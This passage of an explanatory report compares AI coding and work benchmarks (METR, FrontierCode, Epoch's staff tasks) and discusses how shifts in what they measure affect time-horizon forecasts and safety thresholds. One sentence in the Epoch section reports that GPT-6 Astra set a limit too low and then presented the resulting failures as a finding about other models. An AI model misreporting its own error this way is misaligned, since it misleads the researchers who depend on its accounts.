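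Maintainers' reasons for rejecting repairs changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's repairs. Many of its repairs now passed the tests but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and it passed only three more tasks, so the test score reflected little of the improvement.

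Whether the gap is growing is much less certain. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found one exception, but the sample was too small to rule out an exception rate of nearly 20%. The results also don't prove that the models can't write acceptable code, because the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

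FrontierCode builds the maintainers' standard into the benchmark. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote its tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The grading covers correctness, the quality of the agent's tests, style and whether the change goes beyond what the task requires. Hidden tests and a written rubric stand in for the maintainer, so the grading can miss something a maintainer would object to. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gives version 1.1 the verdict "Not enough info".

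Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in the comparison. Fable 5 had scored 48.8% on the main part of the first version. These figures don't show that progress stopped, because the two versions differ and nobody has put their scores on a common scale.

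Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that requires judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which left 22% of the runs without an answer, and then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

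What Epoch's test measures can also shift. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If evaluators keep removing solved tasks, the average score can stay flat while models improve, and it will increasingly reflect whatever the remaining tasks require.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The index therefore doesn't reflect a large difference on this work, but a handful of tasks from one organisation can't show how far that difference extends.

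Agents score much lower on paid freelance projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges rated Claude Fable 5's work as at least equal to a professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The best agent at the benchmark's release scored 2.5%, but the newer models also had stronger harnesses, so the models account for only part of the rise.

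### How a shift changes a forecast

Kapoor and colleagues note that decisions about funding, regulation and safety increasingly rest on measurements such as METR's time horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, predicted from the time-horizon trend that, if its results held for real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

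A working month is about 167 hours. Going from the one-hour horizon of early 2025 to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or about four years at the long-run rate of one every 196 days. Progress has been faster than that. If the horizon is now about a working week and doubles every 110 days, as the report Faisal cites suggests, two doublings remain, and the horizon would reach a month around the middle of 2027.

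A construct shift matters for the forecast's condition about real software work. Suppose that maintainers would accept 60% of the work that passes the tests, whatever the length of the task. Then 83% of an agent's attempts have to pass the tests for half of them to be acceptable. If the slope β in METR's formula is 0.6, an agent with a 167-hour horizon reaches 83% only on tasks of up to about 11 hours. Its horizon for acceptable work has to double nearly four more times to reach a month, which takes another 14 months at the faster rate.

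A constant acceptance rate of 60% changes the date when the agent reaches a one-month horizon, but not the horizon's growth rate. At 50% or below, the agent never reaches a month, because at most half of its work would be acceptable even if it passed every test. In practice, acceptance probably varies with task length, and agents can revise rejected work. If newer models improve mainly in code quality, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, the horizon for acceptable work could grow faster than the published one.

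A similar problem arises if a developer uses a time horizon as a safety threshold for automated AI research. Models can already do software tasks relevant to such research. But Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent human paper. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These are early results based on one paper. If the ability to invent techniques limits automated research, though, agents could cross a threshold based on coding well before they can do the research it is meant to detect.

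The opposite error is more dangerous. When a benchmark nears its ceiling, its curve flattens even if agents are still improving, so a developer could conclude that a dangerous ability had stopped growing. Trends can also underestimate progress in other ways. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. A safety threshold should therefore name the skill that makes the ability dangerous. Before treating a score below the threshold as reassuring, the developer should check that the benchmark still has enough sound, unsolved tasks that require that skill.
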